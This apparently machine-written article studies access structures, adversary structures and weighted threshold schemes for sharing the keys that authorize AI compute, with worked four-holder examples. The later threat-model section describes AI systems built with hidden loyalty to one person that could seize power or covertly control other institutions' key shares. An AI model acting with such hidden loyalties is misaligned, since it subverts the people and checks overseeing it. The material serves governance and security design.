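# Access structures, adversary structures and asymmetric quorums for specifying who may authorize AI compute

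## Keys to AI compute, and why counting keyholders is not enough

In AI policy, "compute" means the processing power of the specialised chips, mostly in large data centers, on which companies train and run AI models. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) argue in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* that governments can regulate compute more easily than data or algorithms, because big clusters of chips are hard to hide, owners can deny others access to the hardware, its quantity is easy to measure, and a few firms dominate the supply chain.

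One way to regulate AI compute is to build chips that work only with permission. If that permission is a digital signature, whoever controls the signing key controls the chips. Several researchers have suggested dividing control of the key among institutions, so that no single company or government could start a dangerous training run (the long computation that produces a model). This leaves open which groups of institutions should be able to start one together. Cryptographers and specialists in fault-tolerant networks have exact tools for specifying these groups and checking whether the arrangement can work. An access structure lists the groups that may act, and an adversary structure lists the groups that might be corrupt. Asymmetric quorums handle cases where the keyholders disagree about whom to suspect.

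### How a key controls a chip

In a digital signature scheme, the owner of a private key can sign messages, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signatures but cannot forge them. A compute licence is a signed, time-limited permission that a chip or data center checks before running. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) distinguishes this kind of licence, which the chip reads, from the export licences that governments issue for chip sales, and describes research on it as being at an early stage.

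*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) describes how the exchange could work. A circuit on the chip generates a nonce, a random number used only once. The chip's owner sends the nonce to an authorizer, who signs a licence valid only for that nonce. The chip checks the signature against a public key fixed in its circuitry and, if the signature is valid, adds to a stored usage allowance. Each operation uses up some of the allowance, and the chip stops when none is left. An old licence can't be reused, because the next nonce will be different. Switching the chip off and on again doesn't help either, because the allowance starts from zero at every power-up.

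Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) point out in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* that a chip's owner ultimately controls what information reaches it and could block a "stop" command. If the chip instead needs a licence that expires, the authorizer can turn it off by not renewing the licence.

This gives a keyholder the power to let anybody compute by signing, and to shut everybody down by preventing a signature. Petrie notes that a thief who obtains the private keys can issue unlimited valid licences, while an attacker who destroys every copy of the keys disables the chips permanently. He suggests guarding against theft with a quorum, meaning that several independent parties must cooperate to use the keys, and against destruction with backups in several places. These remedies conflict somewhat, because each extra backup is another copy that could be stolen. He doesn't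 specify who the parties should be, but mentions domestic regulators or the members of an international agreement as options.

### What researchers have proposed

In this literature, the idea of splitting the authority goes back to Sastry and colleagues, who imagine a "start switch" for large training runs, controlled either by several parties or by a third party. The parties would have digital votes and vetoes, and modified chips would begin a workload only after all of them had signed it. They would sign using a multisignature protocol, in which a message counts as approved only when several keys have signed it. Candidate keyholders include government regulators, independent auditors and an international body. Sastry and colleagues cite as a precedent the permissive action link, the lock that requires several authorized people to unlock a nuclear weapon.

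They call the proposal speculative and think only extreme scenarios might justify it. They also recognize that while a veto stops a lone actor from imposing a risk on everyone else, it gives each holder enormous power to block, including the power to block the progress the arrangement was meant to protect. And a party cannot vote sensibly without knowing something about the training run, whose details may be commercially sensitive.

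Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, includes the same mechanism in a proposed Secure Chips Agreement, a counterpart for AI chips to the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. The chips would start only when all parties have approved the workload, which Belfield describes as "akin to distributing a veto". He adds that smuggled chips would be of little use to anyone who cannot get the approvals.

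The simplest rule is that all parties must approve. A series of three reports on flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or flexHEGs, considers several others. A flexHEG is a tamper-proof enclosure containing an AI chip and a second processor that can check, and optionally restrict, what the chip does. Petrie and colleagues suggest that an operating licence might need a signature from any one of a set of governments, from a majority of them, or from all. The second report, *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025), requires "a sufficient number of pre-specified stakeholders" to approve an update to the rules that the chips enforce, and allows the stakeholders to differ by kind of update.

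The third report, *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), has the most developed rules of the series. Major states or blocs act as "approvers", and all of them must sign any change to the rules. Each version of the rules expires after a set time, perhaps three months, but a majority of approvers can extend the current version, so no single approver can make the rules lapse by withholding its signature. Smaller states could share an approver's seat. Alternatively, states could vote, with some having more votes than others.

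This report shows that the extension rule can be abused whether the number of required signatures is low or high. If one signature is enough to extend the old rules, an approver could publicly agree to stricter rules while secretly signing to keep some of its own data centers on the old ones. If there are three approvers and more than half must sign, two can refuse together and make demands of the third.

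Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), a more recent proposal, names nine founding states for a joint project to build artificial general intelligence: the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. Each founder would receive part of the encrypted model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), and decryption would require two-thirds of the founders to agree. Major decisions would require two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders. The United States would have 52% of the votes, leaving 48% for everyone else, so it could veto any major decision. The proposal does not say who should sign licences for compute.

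Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, surveys twenty hardware mechanisms and puts multiparty control of training runs in the lowest of four feasibility classes, "speculative". He finds no prototype, and he leaves open how to manage the keys, what to do when a signatory does not respond, how to select the signatories, and how much delay the approvals would add. Key management and delay are mostly engineering problems. Selecting signatories and handling those who do not respond are questions about coalitions, meaning which sets of keyholders can act together and which can stop the others from acting. None of these proposals answers them by listing the coalitions that may authorize compute. They use counts instead, sometimes weighted.

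### Shamir's threshold scheme

In 1979, Adi Shamir published the standard method for splitting a secret, such as a private key, into shares for $n$ holders. Any $k$ of them can recover the secret, and any $k-1$ learn nothing about it. The number $k$ is the threshold.

For a threshold of 2 the method needs only a straight line. Do all arithmetic modulo 11, so that 11 wraps round to 0, 12 to 1 and so on, and let the secret be 7. A dealer picks a random slope from 0 to 10, say 3, which gives the line $f(x)=7+3x$. The secret is the height of the line at $x=0$. Three holders receive its heights at 1, 2 and 3:

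$$f(1)=10,\qquad f(2)=13\equiv 2,\qquad f(3)=16\equiv 5 \pmod{11}.$$

Two points determine a line, so any two holders can work back to the secret. Take the first and the third. Between $x=1$ and $x=3$ the height changes by $5-10=-5\equiv 6$, and $6/2=3$ is the slope. One step back from $f(1)$ gives $10-3=7$. (The modulus is a prime because division by any nonzero number then always works.)

The second holder alone knows only that the secret plus twice the slope equals 2. A secret of 0 would require a slope of 1, and a secret of 1 would require a slope of 6, since $1+12=13\equiv 2$. Each of the eleven possible secrets goes with exactly one slope, and the dealer was equally likely to pick any slope, so the share gives no evidence for one secret over another. Without the wrap-around, the second share would be 13, and because twice a whole-number slope is always even, its holder could conclude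 that the secret is odd.

For a higher threshold $k$, the dealer replaces the line with a random polynomial of degree $k-1$. Any $k$ points determine the polynomial, while $k-1$ points are compatible with every possible secret. The arithmetic is the same for a real signing key, but the prime is typically hundreds of bits long.

When holders pool their shares, they reconstruct the key, and any of them could keep a copy and sign alone from then on. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes threshold signing, which avoids this problem because the holders produce a signature jointly and no single party ever reconstructs the key. Commercial services that look after cryptocurrency keys already work this way, so the cryptography is available if a count of keyholders is the right kind of rule for AI compute.

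### Four holders, and no threshold that works

In a hypothetical example, four institutions hold one share each: a frontier AI lab (L), the executive branch of the state where it operates (S), an allied state called Ally One (A), and a court (C). None of the proposals above includes this example.

Suppose L and S may collude. A government can pressure a lab through contracts and regulation, and the two may share an interest in getting ahead of foreign rivals, whatever a court or an ally thinks of the risk. A designer worried about this will want both safety and liveness. Safety here means that L and S together cannot authorize compute without another keyholder. Liveness means that A and C can still authorize it if L and S both refuse to sign.

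Let the threshold be $k$. L and S have two shares between them, so safety requires $k>2$, which means a threshold of at least 3. A and C also have two shares between them, so liveness requires $k\le 2$. No number satisfies both. With only four holders one can also go through every case:

| Threshold | Can L and S authorize alone? | Can A and C authorize alone? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (any one holder) | Yes | Yes |
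| 2 | Yes | Yes |
| 3 (a majority) | No | No |
| 4 (all holders) | No | No |

The design requires a "No" in the middle column and a "Yes" in the last one. But the two columns must agree in every row, because each coalition has two members and a threshold depends only on the number of members. Three of the four rows are "any", "majority" and "all", the options that Petrie and colleagues mention for operating licences.

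Whether liveness is worth having depends on what the licence covers. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* considers the view that vetoes are desirable because they ensure that AI development goes ahead only with the consent of every major stakeholder. That view is reasonable if the licence covers a single risky training run, and a threshold of 3 then prevents the suspected pair from authorizing the run on their own. It is much harder to accept if the licence covers ordinary operation, because chips stop when their licences lapse, and L and S could switch off every service that runs on them by declining to sign.

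Adding a fifth holder would also help. If any $t$ of $n$ holders might collude, the threshold $k$ must satisfy $t<k\le n-t$, so five holders with $t=2$ allow $k=3$. But this works only if the newcomer would not side with L and S, which is a judgement about a particular institution that a count of holders does not include. Using a threshold also means treating a suspicion about one pair as though it applied to all ten possible pairs.

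Weighted votes solve the problem as it stands. If A and C have two votes each, L and S have one each, and authorization requires four, then A and C together have enough votes, while L and S together have only two. But to choose those weights, someone must first decide that A and C together should be able to authorize compute and that L and S should not. That decision is the actual rule, and stating it means naming the coalitions that may authorize compute and those that may not.

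## Access structures: which coalitions may authorize

The coalitions that may authorize compute form an access structure, a concept from secret sharing. The secret here is the private key that signs licences.

Let $P$ be the set of holders. Tassa and Dyn (2009), in *Multipartite Secret Sharing by Bivariate Interpolation*, define an access structure as a collection $\Gamma$ of nonempty subsets of $P$ that is monotone, meaning that

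$$X\in\Gamma \ \text{ and }\ X\subseteq Y \quad\Longrightarrow\quad Y\in\Gamma .$$

If a coalition may authorize, so may every larger coalition that contains it. The coalitions in $\Gamma$ are authorized and the rest are unauthorized. Some authors instead define an access structure as two families, one of qualified sets and one of forbidden sets, as in *Two-Stage Secret Sharing* (2026). This allows for coalitions that learn only part of the secret. $\Gamma$ alone is enough if unauthorized coalitions learn nothing about the secret, which is the requirement for a signing key.

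Take the lab (L), the state executive (S), Ally One (A) and the court (C) again, and suppose that A may authorize compute with either L or C, while L, S and C may authorize it without A. This four-holder rule is as hypothetical as the holders. It satisfies both demands that defeated every threshold, since L and S cannot authorize on their own and A and C can. With four holders there are only fifteen nonempty coalitions to check (AL means A and L together):

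| Size of coalition | Authorized | Unauthorized |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | A, L, S, C |
| 2 | AL, AC | AS, LS, LC, SC |
| 3 | ALS, ALC, ASC, LSC | none |
| 4 | ALSC | none |

So any three holders can authorize, and so can two of the six pairs.

The access structure can be specified without listing every authorized set. An authorized set is minimal if it contains no smaller authorized set, and here the minimal ones are AL, AC and LSC. ALS is authorized too, but only because it contains AL. An unauthorized set is maximal if adding anyone else would make it authorized, and here the maximal ones are AS, LS, LC and SC. *Generalized Secret Sharing using Permutation Ordered Binary System* (Binu and Sreekumar, 2014) explains that either of these short lists determines the whole access structure. A coalition is authorized exactly when it contains a minimal authorized set or, equivalently, when it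 does not fit inside any maximal unauthorized set.

A third way to write the rule is as a logical formula. Benaloh and Leichter (1990), in *Generalized Secret Sharing and Monotone Functions*, match every access structure with formulas that use only AND and OR, in which each letter is true if that holder takes part. Joining the minimal authorized sets with OR, and writing AND by putting letters side by side, gives

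$$A(L \text{ or } C)\ \text{ or }\ LSC .$$

The maximal unauthorized sets lead to a different formula for the same rule. A coalition that doesn't fit inside AS must include L or C, one that doesn't fit inside LS must include A or C, and so on through the list:

$$(L \text{ or } C)(A \text{ or } C)(A \text{ or } S)(A \text{ or } L).$$

The first formula is handier for seeing who can authorize, and the second for seeing who can block.

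### Why a holder cannot vote no

Neither formula contains a NOT, and secret sharing cannot implement one. If A and L can recover the key with their shares, they can still do so when C joins, because they can ignore C's share. *Infinite Secret Sharing* (2013) gives this as the reason for requiring monotonicity, and Benaloh and Leichter find it "hard to imagine a meaningful method" of sharing a secret without it. C can withhold its own share but cannot cancel the other two.

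This rules out some arrangements that sound ordinary in a treaty, such as "A and L may authorize unless the court objects". The nearest rule that shares can enforce is that A, L and C must all take part. If the court is slow to respond or closed, the training run can go ahead under the first rule but not under the second.

*Secret Sharing Schemes with Veto Capabilities* (Blundo, De Santis and colleagues, 1994) presents schemes in which certain minorities can prevent everyone else from reconstructing the secret. A textbook section, *Secret-Sharing Schemes with Prevention*, explains the basic idea with an example of fifty people, who each receive a "yes" share and a "no" share and submit one of them. The secret can be reconstructed only if at least ten people submit yes shares and fewer than twenty submit no shares.

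But this depends on everybody submitting their shares to the same machine. Ten people who know they agree could combine their yes shares elsewhere, without the objectors. The same problem arises if the chip counts the votes, because its owner could hold back objections as easily as a "stop" command. A "no" is therefore only as reliable as the machine that collects the votes, whereas withholding a share doesn't depend on a machine.

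Specialists in voting theory often use the United Nations Security Council as an example. Hameed and Slinko (2013), in *A Characterization of Ideal Weighted Secret Sharing Schemes*, describe its rule as requiring a yes from all five permanent members and from at least nine of the fifteen members in total. This rule is monotone, and key shares could enforce it. In practice, though, a permanent member can abstain without blocking a resolution. Key shares cannot reproduce this, because a member who abstains and a member who refuses both contribute no share. A key-sharing scheme that copied the rule as described would therefore give the permanent members a stronger veto than they have at the UN.

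### Veto holders and blocking coalitions

Hameed and Slinko point out that an access structure is the same mathematical object as a simple game, which von Neumann and Morgenstern defined in 1944 to study voting. Authorized coalitions are the "winning" ones. Voting theory has names for three extreme positions. A vetoer, or veto holder, belongs to every minimal authorized set. A dummy belongs to none, so its signature never makes a difference. A passer can authorize alone.

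Nobody has a veto under the four-holder rule, because A is missing from LSC, L is missing from AC, and both S and C are missing from AL. There are no dummies either, since even S is needed in LSC. By contrast, the United States would have a veto over major decisions in Forethought's proposed AGI project. If all holders must sign, each has a veto. In *How to Share a Secret* (1979), which introduced his threshold scheme, Shamir recommends such schemes for "mutually suspicious individuals with conflicting interests" but warns that giving each member a veto can paralyze the group.

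Even if no holder has an individual veto, several holders together can still block authorization. A coalition can block if the holders outside it form an unauthorized set, so a veto holder is a blocking coalition of one. The brackets in the second formula give the smallest blocking coalitions, which are LC, AC, AS and AL. If both holders in a bracket refuse, that bracket is false and the whole formula fails. L and S can't block together, because A and C can still authorize without them. Mathematicians call the family of blocking coalitions the dual of the access structure.

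### Weighted rules

Any monotone list of coalitions is a legitimate access structure, but institutions usually want a rule they can state in one sentence. Simmons's *Prepositioned Shared Secret and/or Shared Control Schemes* treats the standard families as special cases of such lists, distinguished only by having concise descriptions. A threshold rule, such as "any three of four holders", is the most concise.

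Weighted structures generalize thresholds by giving each holder $i$ a weight $w_i\ge 0$ and letting a coalition authorize if its weights add up to at least a quota $q$. In Shamir's example, as Binu and Sreekumar retell it, a company lets three executives act together, or a vice-president with any executive, or the president alone. An ordinary threshold scheme with a threshold of 3 can implement this if the president gets three shares, each vice-president two and each executive one. For the Security Council, Hameed and Slinko use a weight of 7 for permanent members, 1 for the others, and a quota of 39. The five permanent members have a total weight of 35, so they need four more votes. If one of them is missing, the remaining fourteen members reach only $28+10=38$.

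The four-holder rule is also a weighted rule, with A = 3, L = 2, C = 2, S = 1 and a quota of 5. To verify this it is enough to add up the minimal authorized sets and the maximal unauthorized ones, because every other coalition either contains one of the former or fits inside one of the latter:

| Coalition | Total weight | Reaches 5? |
|---|---|---|
| AL | 3 + 2 = 5 | Yes |
| AC | 3 + 2 = 5 | Yes |
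| LSC | 2 + 1 + 2 = 5 | Yes |
| AS | 3 + 1 = 4 | No |
| LC | 2 + 2 = 4 | No |
| LS | 2 + 1 = 3 | No |
| SC | 1 + 2 = 3 | No |

A small change to the numbers can produce a very different rule. If A, L and C have three votes each, S has one and the quota is 6, then any two of the first three can authorize. S has a tenth of the votes but is a dummy, meaning that its vote never changes the outcome. A government that accepted these terms would be named in the treaty and hold a key share, but it would have no influence over authorization.

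Membership may also change, for instance when another ally joins. Francati, Giammusso and Venturi (2026), in *Beyond the Linear Barrier*, construct weighted schemes in which new parties can keep joining, and each arrival can change the threshold, without the dealer ever updating old shares. One of these schemes also lets existing parties' weights change, but its privacy guarantee is weaker.

### Compartments, and a rule that no weights can express

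Sometimes a scheme must require signatures from each of several groups, so that extra signatures from one group can't make up for missing ones from another. Simmons (1990), in *How to (Really) Share a Secret*, calls such schemes compartmented. His example is a treaty under which an action requires agreement from two members of a Russian control team and two members of a US team. A version for compute might require two of the three security officers at a lab and two of the three at a regulator.

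Tassa and Dyn distinguish two kinds of compartmented rule, both of which they say "protect democracy". One requires a minimum number of signatures from each group so that weak groups aren't left out, and the other limits how many are counted from each group so that strong groups can't dominate. Suppose the groups are labs, governments and courts, and that four signatures are necessary. With a minimum of one per group, the smallest authorized coalitions have two members from one group and one from each of the others. A maximum of two per group allows those coalitions, and also allows two labs and two governments to authorize without a court. The rule with a maximum is still monotone, because a third lab's signature just isn't counted, and the coalition keeps whatever permission it had without it.

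The simplest compartmented rule is one lab holder and one state holder. Let the lab have two officers, $a$ and $b$, and the state two more, $c$ and $d$, so that neither side depends on one person being available. The rule is ($a$ or $b$) and ($c$ or $d$). No assignment of weights can express it. Suppose there were weights with a quota $t$. The pairs $ac$ and $bd$ are authorized, so

$$w_a+w_c\ge t,\qquad w_b+w_d\ge t,\qquad\text{and hence}\qquad w_a+w_b+w_c+w_d\ge 2t .$$

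The pairs $ab$ and $cd$ are unauthorized, because each comes from one side only. So

$$w_a+w_b<t,\qquad w_c+w_d<t,\qquad\text{and hence}\qquad w_a+w_b+w_c+w_d<2t .$$

The same four weights cannot total both at least $2t$ and less than $2t$, so the weights don't exist.

Weights cannot express this rule because they put all the holders on a single scale. In a weighted rule, if one holder is a more useful partner than another in one coalition, it is at least as useful in every other. Here $c$ is a better partner than $b$ for $a$, who needs somebody from the state, but $b$ is the better partner for $d$.

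Benaloh and Leichter proved the corresponding result for the rule "$a$ and $b$ together, or $c$ and $d$ together", which would suit two governments that each require two people to approve but can act independently. In their slightly different proof, the heavier member of each pair must have at least half the quota, so the two heavier members reach the quota together, although they belong to different governments.

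Both arguments are cases of a general test. Hameed and Slinko call a set of authorized coalitions a "certificate of nonweightedness" if the coalitions can trade members among themselves and all end up unauthorized. In the first example, $ac$ and $bd$ exchange $c$ for $b$ and become $ab$ and $cd$. Trading leaves the total weight unchanged, so no weights can represent a rule that has such a certificate. Conversely, weights can represent any rule that has no certificate of any length, a theorem they credit to Elgot (1960).

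Counting all the possible access structures for a given number of named holders shows that rules that cannot be expressed with weights are not rare. The count includes rules that leave some holders as dummies, and every threshold rule is also a weighted rule.

| Number of holders | Threshold rules | Weighted rules | All access structures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 148 | 166 |
| 5 | 5 | 3,285 | 7,579 |

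Weights can express nearly all possible rules for four holders, but fewer than half of those for five. Secret sharing can still enforce the rules that weights can't express. For example, to require one lab holder and one state holder, a dealer can split the key into a lab part and a state part, then give both lab holders a copy of the lab part and both state holders a copy of the state part.

### Hierarchical rules

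In a hierarchy, junior holders can sometimes stand in for senior ones. Simmons considers a bank vault that either two vice-presidents or three senior tellers can open. With a separate threshold scheme for each group, one vice-president and two tellers absurdly could not open the vault. He therefore lets senior members count as junior ones when needed to reach the junior threshold. For compute keys, such a rule might be "any two governments, or any three holders, whether governments or companies".

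Part of his motivation was military. If an enemy destroys the upper levels of command, the lower levels should still be able to act if more of them agree. The equivalent for compute would be companies keeping ordinary services running while governments are unreachable. However, three companies could also act when the governments are reachable and would have refused.

Under both Shamir's weights and Simmons's hierarchy, a large enough group of juniors can act without any senior. Tassa (2007) objects to this in *Hierarchical Threshold Secret Sharing*, where he wants a bank transfer to require three employees, at least one of them a department manager. In his version, a coalition must satisfy all the conditions instead of just one. "Three signatures, at least one from a government" is a rule of this type. It seems the better choice for approving a single dangerous training run, where acting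 without a government is worse than waiting for one.

Adding one member can make it impossible to express Tassa's rule with weights. Suppose the rule requires three signatures, at least one of them from a government, and there are two governments and three companies. A weight of 3 for each government, 2 for each company and a quota of 7 works, because a government and two companies have exactly 7, while two governments alone or three companies alone have only 6. Now add a fourth company. The six members can be split into two authorized coalitions, each with one government and two companies, so their total weight must be at least twice the quota. They can also be split into the two governments, who are one signature short, and the four companies, who have no government among them. Both of these coalitions are unauthorized, so the same total must be less than twice the quota, and no weights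 can satisfy both conditions. A treaty that began with weighted votes might therefore have to abandon them when a new company joined, even though its members still wanted the same rule.

In *Hierarchical Simple Games*, Gvozdeva, Hameed and Slinko (2011) note that hierarchical rules can seldom be expressed as weighted voting. They also prove that Simmons's and Tassa's types are duals, so the coalitions that can block a rule of one type form a hierarchy of the other. For example, if two governments and four companies hold keys and a rule requires three signatures, at least one from a government, then both governments together can block authorization, as can any four of the six holders. Parties negotiating a rule of Tassa's type are therefore also negotiating a rule of Simmons's type that determines who can stop compute.

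### How much power each holder has

Holders will want to know how much influence a proposed rule gives them. One standard measure is the Banzhaf index, which Lionel Penrose first devised in 1946. A holder is critical in an authorized coalition if the coalition would become unauthorized without it. Each such case is called a swing, and the index compares the holders' swings. Under the four-holder rule they are as follows:

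| Holder | Coalitions in which it is critical | Swings | Share of all 12 swings |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | AL, AC, ALS, ALC, ASC | 5 | 42% |
| L | AL, ALS, LSC | 3 | 25% |
| C | AC, ASC, LSC | 3 | 25% |
| S | LSC | 1 | 8% |

For any one holder, the other three can divide into signers and refusers in eight ways. A, the ally, decides the outcome in five of them, and S, the executive of the state where the lab operates, decides it in one. Nobody has a veto, but A has by far the most power and S the least, so S's state could plausibly refuse to sign such a treaty.

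The weights are a poor guide to how much power each holder has. Suppose A has 11 votes, L and C have 10 each and S has 9, with a quota of 21 out of 40. The votes are almost equal and the quota is a bare majority, but this is the same four-holder rule as before, because AL and AC have 21 votes each, LSC has 29, and no other pair has more than 20. S has 22.5% of the votes but only one of the twelve swings. Larger electorates allow much bigger discrepancies. *Worst-case Bounds on Power vs. Proportion in Weighted Voting Games* (2021) gives an example in which a player with 3,200 of 64,001 votes, or 5%, has a Banzhaf index close to 1, because the many small votes nearly cancel out and the large player then decides the outcome.

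The index's main assumption is that every combination of the other holders is equally likely. Real institutions don't decide at random, and this example began with the suspicion that L and S might collude. If L and S always act together, they are effectively one holder. Any two of A, C and the L–S bloc can then authorize, but none can alone, so all three have equal power and A keeps its lead only if L and S decide separately.

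Sehrawat and Desmedt (2020), in *Access Structure Hiding Secret Sharing from Novel Set Systems and Vector Families*, warn that a public access structure also shows attackers which targets are most valuable. Under the four-holder rule, an attacker would start with A's share, since that share and one from L or C are enough. They also observe that a public structure makes some parties publicly accept that the others don't trust them. Their scheme hides the access structure until an authorized coalition comes together, which suits their example of a will in a family whose members are easily offended. States seem unlikely to join a compute agreement on those terms, because they would have to accept key shares without knowing what they could do with them.

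## Adversary structures: which coalitions are assumed corrupt

The four-holder rule lets A and C together authorize compute, but not L and S together, because of a suspicion that L and S might both be corrupt. The rule doesn't state this suspicion, and anyone who wants to check the rule has to write down all such suspicions as exactly as the rule itself. The result is an adversary structure, the family of all coalitions that the design assumes might be corrupt at the same time.

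An adversary structure is the collection of sets of players who can cheat together without breaking a protocol's security. Earlier protocols limited only the number of cheaters. Hirt and Maurer introduced the concept in *Complete Characterization of Adversaries Tolerable in Secure Multi-Party Computation* (1997) and treated it more fully in *Player Simulation and General Adversary Structures in Perfect Multiparty Computation* (2000). Multi-party computation allows several parties to compute something together while each keeps its own input private. In threshold signing, for example, the inputs are key shares and the result is a signature. As Fitzi, Hirt and Maurer explain in *General Adversaries in Unconditional Multi-party Computation* (1999), adversary structures adapt access structures to this setting.

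Access structures are closed under adding members. An adversary structure $\mathcal Z$ is closed under removing them:

$$X\in\mathcal Z \ \text{ and }\ Y\subseteq X \quad\Longrightarrow\quad Y\in\mathcal Z .$$

If L and S might both be corrupt, it is also possible that only one of them is. The attacker may corrupt any one coalition in $\mathcal Z$, and the honest parties don't know which. So even if LS and A are both in $\mathcal Z$, the design has to withstand L, S and A all being corrupt at once only if ALS is in $\mathcal Z$ too.

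### A list for the four holders

Suppose the designer has three worries: that the lab and the executive might collude, that the executive might capture the court, and that the ally might defect. These give the coalitions LS, SC and A. Adding the smaller coalitions inside them and comparing the result with the four-holder rule sorts the fifteen nonempty coalitions into three groups:

| | Coalitions |
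|---|---|
| Authorized | AL, AC, ALS, ALC, ASC, LSC, ALSC |
| Unauthorized and corruptible | A, L, S, C, LS, SC |
| Unauthorized but not corruptible | AS, LC |

No coalition is both authorized and corruptible, as safety requires. AS and LC are neither. The rule requires L or C to join A and S, even though the designer doesn't suspect A and S of colluding. "Not corruptible" means only that at least one member is honest, so LC isn't corruptible even though either L or C alone might be corrupt.

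The parties decide the access structure, and they can write it into a treaty and enforce it with key shares, but the adversary structure is a claim about the world. It may be false even if every government signs it, and it can become false later, for instance when a new government appoints new judges. The third group in the table gives some room for error. If the lab had been bribing the judges, LC would be corruptible, but the rule would still be safe because L and C cannot authorize on their own. If the lab had been bribing the ally instead, the rule would be unsafe.

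The maximal sets LS, SC and A specify the whole family, because if some parties might fail together, any subset of them might too. Brazitikos and Zikas (2024) list only the maximal sets for this reason in *General Adversary Structures in Byzantine Agreement and Multi-Party Computation*. It is also enough to check a rule against the maximal sets. If L and S cannot authorize together, neither can alone, and if A and C can authorize without L and S, then A, C and S can authorize without L.

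Specialists in distributed computing call such a list a fail-prone system. Malkhi and Reiter (1998), in *Byzantine quorum systems*, define it as a collection of sets of servers, none contained in another, one of which contains all the faulty servers. *Asymmetric Distributed Trust* (2019) notes that this is the same as the list of maximal sets in an adversary structure, which Hirt and Maurer introduced independently. An example in *Iterative Approximate Byzantine Consensus under a Generalized Fault Model* (2012) has nearly the same form as the list used here. It has four nodes, and the only failures allowed are node 1 alone, node 2 alone, or one or both of nodes 3 and 4.

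A threshold assumption is the special case in which the list contains every coalition of a certain size. Cachin, Kursawe and Poritz (2002), in *Full Design of Dependable Third Party Services*, consider thresholds appropriate for independent failures but not for malicious ones, and note that adversary structures can express more than weighted thresholds. Suppose two rival governments have two keyholders each, and colleagues might collude but rivals would not. No weights can express this assumption, for the same reason that none could express the rule requiring one lab officer and one state officer.

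Listing the maximal corruptible sets becomes unwieldy as the number of holders grows. With twenty holders, assuming that any six might be corrupt means listing 38,760 sets. Hirt and Tschudi (2013) recommend general adversaries particularly for small groups, where they match real requirements better than thresholds do (*Efficient General-Adversary Multi-Party Computation*). A handful of institutions holding keys to AI compute would be such a group.

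### From threats to coalitions

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) describes threats that a designer could turn into a list of coalitions to assume corrupt. It argues that a small group, or even one person, could use AI that surpasses top human experts to seize power, including in an established democracy. Dictators have always needed soldiers and officials to cooperate, but such AI could replace both. The people most likely to attempt this, according to the report, are leaders of frontier AI projects, heads of state and military officials.

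These are people, but the list must name key holders, so each person has to be matched to a holder. The leader of an AI project corresponds to L. The head of state and the generals both correspond to S, since the military usually answers to the head of state. If the defence ministry had its own key, it would be a separate holder, but it would probably belong in every corruptible set that contains S. Forethought does not match people to holders, so the list is hypothetical, as are the holders.

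In one of the report's scenarios, the US government centralises frontier AI development in 2030 and puts Dr Nathan Reeves in charge. Reeves replaces his researchers with AI systems that obey only him and has them build a secret loyalty to him into every later system, including the military's. When the president tries to escalate a foreign conflict, Reeves orders combat robots to surround the White House. LS covers this case, in which Reeves and the president have become enemies, as well as any in which they are partners. It also covers the case where Reeves's software controls the executive's key share without the executive knowing, because a holder counts as corrupt if the attacker controls its share, whatever the people who work there intend.

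SC corresponds to a scenario in which a president fills the executive branch with AI systems that put presidential orders first, and the president pressures the judiciary into allowing it. A court that yields to that pressure might also sign a compute licence it would rather refuse.

The ally is included partly to supervise the others. Forethought recommends that courts and, ideally, allied nations oversee any centralised AI project, which is a reason to give keys to C and A. But an ally has its own interests and could leave the agreement, demand concessions in return for its signature, or hand its share to someone else, so the list of possibly corrupt coalitions includes A by itself.

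The list's most doubtful omission is LSC, since a head of state who has captured the court could plausibly put pressure on the lab as well. Adding LSC would make the four-holder rule unsafe, because those three can authorize together. Barring them from doing so would give A a veto, although A is itself under suspicion. With these four holders, a designer has to assume either that the domestic institutions will not all fail together, as this list does, or that the ally will not defect.

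### Why holders fail together

Malkhi and Reiter give two reasons why servers might fail together. An attacker may capture several that are near each other or under the same administration, or break into several that have identical hardware and software. *Consensus Beyond Thresholds* (2020) quotes Werner Vogels of Amazon, who calls the assumption that failures are uncorrelated "absolutely unrealistic".

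It also cites an example by Cachin with one server for each combination of four locations and four operating systems. An attacker who takes over one whole location and every server running one operating system controls $4+4-1=7$ of the sixteen servers. Many threshold protocols need more than three times as many servers as faulty ones, so with sixteen servers they can tolerate only five faults. A system designed around these sets of seven can tolerate any one of them, because any three such sets together miss at least one server.

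Institutions have other ties. If the head of state appoints the officials who look after the court's share, S and C are likely to fail together. L, S and C are all in the same jurisdiction, and a lab that depends on government contracts is easy to coerce. Some of these ties can be cut. If the legislature appointed those officials instead, the designer would have less reason to list SC in the adversary structure.

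Shared equipment can be worse. If all four holders bought the same model of hardware security module (a tamper-resistant device for storing keys), a single flaw could expose every share, and no access structure is safe when everyone is corrupt. The holders would have to use different suppliers. Forethought gives similar advice about military AI, where one developer's systems might design most of the weapons and leave them all with the same vulnerabilities. The lab's own models could also be shared equipment. If the court and the ally both used them to maintain their signing software, and the models were secretly loyal to the lab's chief executive, one person could control shares in three supposedly independent institutions.

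### Leaking, lying and going silent

Fitzi and colleagues distinguish passive corruption, in which the attacker can read everything a player knows but the player still follows the protocol, from active corruption, in which the attacker takes full control of the player. Each entry in their adversary structure is therefore a pair $(D,E)$, in which the attacker actively corrupts the players in $D$ and passively corrupts those in $E$.

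For the keyholders, $(\{S\},\{C\})$ could describe a corrupt executive that has copied the court's share but cannot tell the judges what to do. The executive can use both shares, so this is as bad for safety as SC. It is less harmful to liveness, because the court can still sign and only S can refuse. Distinguishing active from passive corruption can allow stronger protection. Earlier three-player protocols could withstand passive corruption of any one player. Those of Fitzi and colleagues can also withstand active corruption of either of two specified players, provided the attacker corrupts only one player in total.

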